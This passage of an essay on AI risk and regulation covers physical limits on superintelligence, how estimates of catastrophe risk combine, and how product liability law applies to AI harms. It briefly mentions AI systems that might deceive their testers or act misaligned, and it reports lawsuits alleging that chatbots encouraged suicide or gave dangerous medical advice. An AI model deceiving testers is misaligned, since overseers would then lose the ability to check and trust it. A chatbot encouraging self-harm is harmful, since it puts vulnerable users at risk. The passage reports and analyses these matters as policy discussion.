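Other sceptics think superintelligence is physically impossible. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, complains that debates about it neglect "the physical reality of computation". *Superintelligence as Mathematical Abstraction* (2026), a preprint, goes further and calls superintelligence "physically unrealizable". It cites thermodynamics, information theory and combinatorial explosion, in which a problem's possible solutions multiply until no computer could check them all.

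Chess is a simple test of the argument from combinatorial explosion. There are more possible games of chess than atoms in the observable universe, so no machine will ever examine them all. Chess programs still beat every human player, because they only need to search well enough to outplay a human, who can't examine all the games either.

Thermodynamics sets a limit that is easier to calculate. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, the smallest unit a computer stores, must release a minimum amount of heat:

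E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current chips use far more energy. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that went into wide use in 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and can do at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. Dividing the power by the speed gives 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation, about 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

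The comparison overstates the room for improvement, since one calculation erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. Real machines also use energy to move data, and fetching a number from memory can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. Engineers may therefore reach practical limits long before Landauer's limit.

Still, the calculation shows that endless growth is impossible with ordinary computing. If chips became 50% more efficient every year, they would use up a 150,000-fold margin in about 30 years. Reversible computers could in principle go below the limit by not erasing information, but they are still experimental. Better algorithms could also get more out of each calculation, though not without limit.

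The same calculation doesn't show that machines can't surpass people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits human intelligence at that power, and it would be a strange coincidence if it permitted nothing better. Signals in a cable travel over a million times faster than nerve signals, which reach at most about 120 metres a second. A data centre can also be far larger than a brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. If machines ever became as efficient as brains, the 946 megawatts of computing equipment at xAI's Colossus 2 could run the equivalent of 47 million brains.

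Much of the disagreement comes from how superintelligence is defined. Physics rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but nothing in Landauer's formula rules out one that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, also say that it would not be omnipotent. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve and eventually level off, as it does in other natural systems, but nobody knows how high it will go before then.

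### Multiplying the steps

The chance of the catastrophe is the chance that capability rises far enough, multiplied by the chance of each later step given the earlier ones. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50 per cent chance gets about 6 per cent overall. Someone who gives each step 10 per cent gets 1 in 10,000, which is more than 600 times smaller. Reasonable people can therefore reach very different totals from much smaller disagreements about each step.

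Someone would have to give each step a chance of about 6 per cent to reach 1 in 80,000, the break-even point in the invented example. That is very hard to defend for rising capability in late 2026, and the British test makes it hard to defend for misalignment. A sceptic who accepted both of those steps as certain could still reach 1 in 80,000 by giving the other two a chance of about 1 in 280 each. This is not absurd, because the evidence on the means to do damage is thin, but such confidence requires a strong argument, and dependence on human workers and unused checkpoints don't amount to one. The steps also describe only one route to catastrophe, and people who deliberately use AI to make a pathogen would add to the risk.

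The danger therefore looks credible enough to deserve serious attention, though nobody can responsibly put a precise number on it. Critics of doom talk would have a stronger case if they questioned whether research and warnings reduce the danger instead of denying it. The invented example assumed that money could lower the risk by a hundredth. If a research programme achieves nothing, even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no reason to pay for it. A public warning that leads nobody to do anything useful is also hard to justify, whatever the level of risk.

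## Can existing laws deal with these harms?

Osborne proposes regulating AI under existing laws. Someone who has been harmed can sue the company responsible, as Andrea Bartz did over pirated books. Public authorities can also enforce the law by inspecting a workplace, refusing a permit or fining a company.

A person who sues for damages usually has to show that the company broke a legal duty and that the breach caused a loss. An authority often has to prove only the breach. In the dispute over xAI's gas turbines, for example, it is enough to prove that the turbines needed a permit and had none, without showing that they gave a particular neighbour asthma.

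Courts and authorities can order a company to pay compensation or a fine, or to stop what it is doing. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, went further and made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. The agency relied on a 1938 ban on deceptive business practices.

AI-specific law can require a developer to test a system, document it or disclose its risks before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's main AI law, says existing legislation gives some protection but not enough. Its example is a job applicant who may have suffered discrimination but cannot find out why an AI system rejected them. The Commission proposed the law, so it was likely to conclude that Europe needed it, but the difficulty is real because people seldom sue over a wrong they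 don't know about.

However, some existing laws apply before any harm occurs. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction, and medicines regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. The laws that apply only after an injury are mainly liability laws.

### When is a product defective?

Product liability is a maker's legal duty to compensate people injured by its defective products. Under strict product liability, the injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. If a kettle's handle snaps and the water scalds someone, that person need only prove that the handle was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

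American courts recognise product defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. One kettle may leave the factory with a cracked handle, every kettle of that model may have a weak handle, or the maker may fail to warn that the handle gets hot. Chatbot cases are mostly about design and warnings, because millions of people use the same model. In many states, someone who alleges a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible. For a chatbot, a safer design might be a version that ends conversations about self-harm and directs the user to a crisis line.

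It is less clear that a chatbot is a product. Judges developed these rules for physical objects and have been reluctant to apply them to words. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. A chatbot is software, but it mostly produces words.

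### American lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The defendants had argued that the characters' words were speech, which the US constitution protects, but Conway was not prepared to accept this at that early stage. She treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where Garcia objected to ideas the characters expressed.

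In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and ideas. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, it does so in words that result from how its developers trained it.

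Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and that OpenAI released the model after too little safety testing. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

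More such suits have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes "mounting litigation" over self-harm, and in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) reports a claim by a man with bipolar disorder that a chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. On 16 October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

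Proving causation is a serious obstacle in these cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died by suicide even if they had never used ChatGPT, and it may have kept others alive. A court has to decide how ChatGPT affected one person, usually from a chat log and the testimony of people who knew them.

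Claims over violence against others are even harder. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Bad medical advice may be easier to link to an injury. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If she followed the schedule, doctors can say fairly confidently how stopping the drug would have affected her.

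### The revised European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product, even when the maker gives it away. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A chart by Pliauskaite (2024) in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* lists AI systems and software that runs over the internet among the products the directive covers.

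Suppose a woman in Munich follows a chatbot's tapering schedule and dies of a seizure. Her parents could bring a claim under the new EU product liability rules if the company put the chatbot on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products. However, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. AI companies replace their models so often that the cutoff date should soon matter little.

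The parents would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused their daughter's death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, so a clause telling users not to ask medical questions may not help a company that knows they ask anyway. The company also can't use its terms to limit or exclude its liability to the person it injured.

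The company holds most of the evidence that would prove a defect. For instance, it may have tested how often the model gives dangerous advice about medication. If the parents can make their claim plausible, perhaps with the chat log, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective.

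The court must also presume a defect if the chatbot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Once the parents establish a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if defects of that kind typically cause such deaths. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the parents need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

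It also gives companies defences. A maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was software or a missing safety update within the maker's control. Unless national law rules it out, the maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for bad medical advice, which developers know about, but it would be much stronger for behaviour nobody had foreseen, which a misaligned system might well show.

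The directive does not clearly settle whether a chatbot's bad advice is a product defect. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian reader who had followed a newspaper's advice to treat pain with grated horseradish. The article said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a tapering schedule is also just information. The parents could reply that their complaint is about the software that produced the schedule, which is more convincing if testing shows that the model often makes such mistakes.

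Lawyers expect the changes to help claimants. The law firm Covington (2025) predicts more claims because the new rules cover software and more kinds of damage, including psychological harm. The new rules also cover the first €500 of property damage, which the old rules excluded.

### Will the new rules be ready?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. These laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive except where it allows. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* nevertheless found that differences were emerging between countries' draft laws, and that many countries were making no progress.

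Germany is nearly ready to apply its new product liability law. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the Bundestag had passed the law. German consumers can also claim for lost data from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026) complains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not even put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

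The delay could matter to an Austrian injured by a faulty app, because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until the country has turned it into national law. Until then, an Austrian court would have to apply the existing statute, interpreting it in line with the directive where the wording allows. The claimant might also seek compensation indirectly, by suing the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

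The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national fault-based rules by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Pure financial loss is one of the gaps this left. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses their AI agents cause. Under the revised product liability rules, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses someone's money.

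The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the groups that usually support the Commission's president in the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the rules. A Green MEP who wants them back told colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But product liability already covers products like phone chargers. New rules would do more for people whose harm involves no injury, damaged property or lost data.

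### Why product liability misses Osborne's three harms

The revised directive covers only listed types of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for lost or corrupted private data. They can also recover financial losses that follow from these, such as wages lost while in hospital.

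The list includes PTSD but not a data worker's unpaid hours. A moderator who develops PTSD has to show that a defective product caused it, but the software that displayed the violent videos worked as its makers intended, and the harm came from the job.

Copyright infringement falls outside product liability for a different reason. If a company copies a novelist's book, she still has the book, so the company hasn't damaged or destroyed her property. She has lost a fee or some control over her work, and copyright law protects those interests.

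People living near a gas-powered data centre may develop asthma, which is a personal injury. But a polluting turbine doesn't make the chatbot it powers defective, and the turbine itself may pollute without being defective. Damage to the climate or to a river isn't covered either, since only individuals can claim, and only for their own losses.

People who suffer these harms therefore have to rely on other laws.

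| Harm | Main law | Who can sue or enforce | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour exploitation | Employment law, usually of the country where the work takes place | Workers, unions, labour inspectors | The AI company usually isn't the employer |
| Copyright infringement | Copyright law of the country where the copying takes place | Copyright owners | Fair use or another exception may permit the training |
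| Environmental damage | Air, water and planning law | Regulators and, in some countries, residents and campaign groups | Permits deal with single sites rather than AI's total electricity use, and regulators may not enforce them |
| Personal injury | Product liability and negligence | The injured person or the family | It is hard to prove that an AI system caused the injury |

The gaps in the law differ, so no single reform would close them all. Making AI companies answerable for their contractors would help data workers, but it would not help a novelist if courts decide that training on her book is fair use.

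### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Developers must manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight before they sell such a system.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. But EU lawmakers amended the Act shortly before that date, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

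| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
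| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the amendments only buy time.

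The delay also weakens product liability. Courts presume that a product is defective when it has broken a mandatory safety rule, so the AI Act's duties would make it easier for injured people to prove their case. Until those duties start, claimants have to look for a breach of some other rule. One reason not to treat existing law and AI-specific law as alternatives is that a general liability law works better when a more specific law defines a safe AI system.

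### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In the United States, most AI-specific law comes from the states, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

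None of these is an Act of Congress. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. He is probably right about the executive order. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an order to federal officials doesn't by itself change what a state may enact.

Pressure can change a law without a court ruling, though. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law to prevent discrimination by automated systems. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

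Congress could override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

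Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, called for the federal rules to be a floor, so that states could keep laws that protect people better. Someone would still have to decide which law protects people better if, for example, a state required more frequent audits and federal law required more thorough ones.

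Osborne's approach has an advantage because the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law unchanged. States' ordinary rules on negligence and defective products would remain in force even if their AI laws did not.

### The case for relying on existing laws

Existing laws apply today, and judges have decades of experience with them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed and applied ordinary rules on careless misstatements, without needing to define AI or measure how capable the chatbot was.

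General laws are also harder to weaken or remove by lobbying. Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, Colorado replaced its AI law, and the Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive. The start date of the revised product liability rules, which also apply to makers of kettles and cars, did not change. An AI company that wanted to abolish copyright would have to fight publishers, film studios and record labels, but hardly any other industry would defend a rule that applies only to AI developers.

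Governments can still weaken a general law by refusing to enforce it or by siding with the defendant, as the US government did with OpenAI and xAI. The Clean Air Act suit survived because private groups may enforce that law when the authorities won't, which isn't possible under laws that only a regulator can enforce.

### What existing laws cannot do

Lawsuits are slow. Daniel Motaung sued Meta in Kenya in 2022, and four years later he was still waiting for the main hearing. Lawsuits are also expensive, which favours companies that can spread the cost of a legal defence over millions of customers. A settlement may compensate the people who sued but leave the legal question undecided, as happened with Character Technologies.

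Borders make legal claims harder for some people than for others. Under the revised EU rules, someone injured by an American product can sue its importer or European representative as well as its maker. A moderator in Nairobi has no comparable European company to sue and first has to persuade Kenyan courts that they have jurisdiction over Meta. A copyright owner may find that a model was trained on their work in a country that permits it.

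Liability law is also of little use when an AI system misbehaves but injures nobody. The British test caused no known damage, so probably nobody would have a product liability claim. The revised EU rules exempt a maker that never put the product on the market or into service, which could exclude accidents inside a laboratory. They also compensate only individuals, and the victim in the Hugging Face incident was a company.

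For a very large disaster, the threat of paying damages is too weak even if the law applies. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. A precaution that costs $20 billion and halves the risk would prevent $50 billion in expected damage but save the company only $5 billion. A company that cared only about its own losses would not pay for it.

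In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial answer: when an AI system causes a small injury in a way that could easily have led to a disaster, courts could add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Companies would then pay for some of the danger while they still have the money. But this depends on a smaller accident happening first and on someone suing over it.

If a disaster happens without smaller accidents first, only rules that apply before release can deal with it, and existing law has few suitable ones. Regulators can test a new drug's effects against a known disease in a few thousand patients, but they have no comparable trial for a model that might deceive its testers. AI-specific law could require developers to look for such behaviour and let the government stop a release, though its effectiveness would depend on how reliable the tests were.
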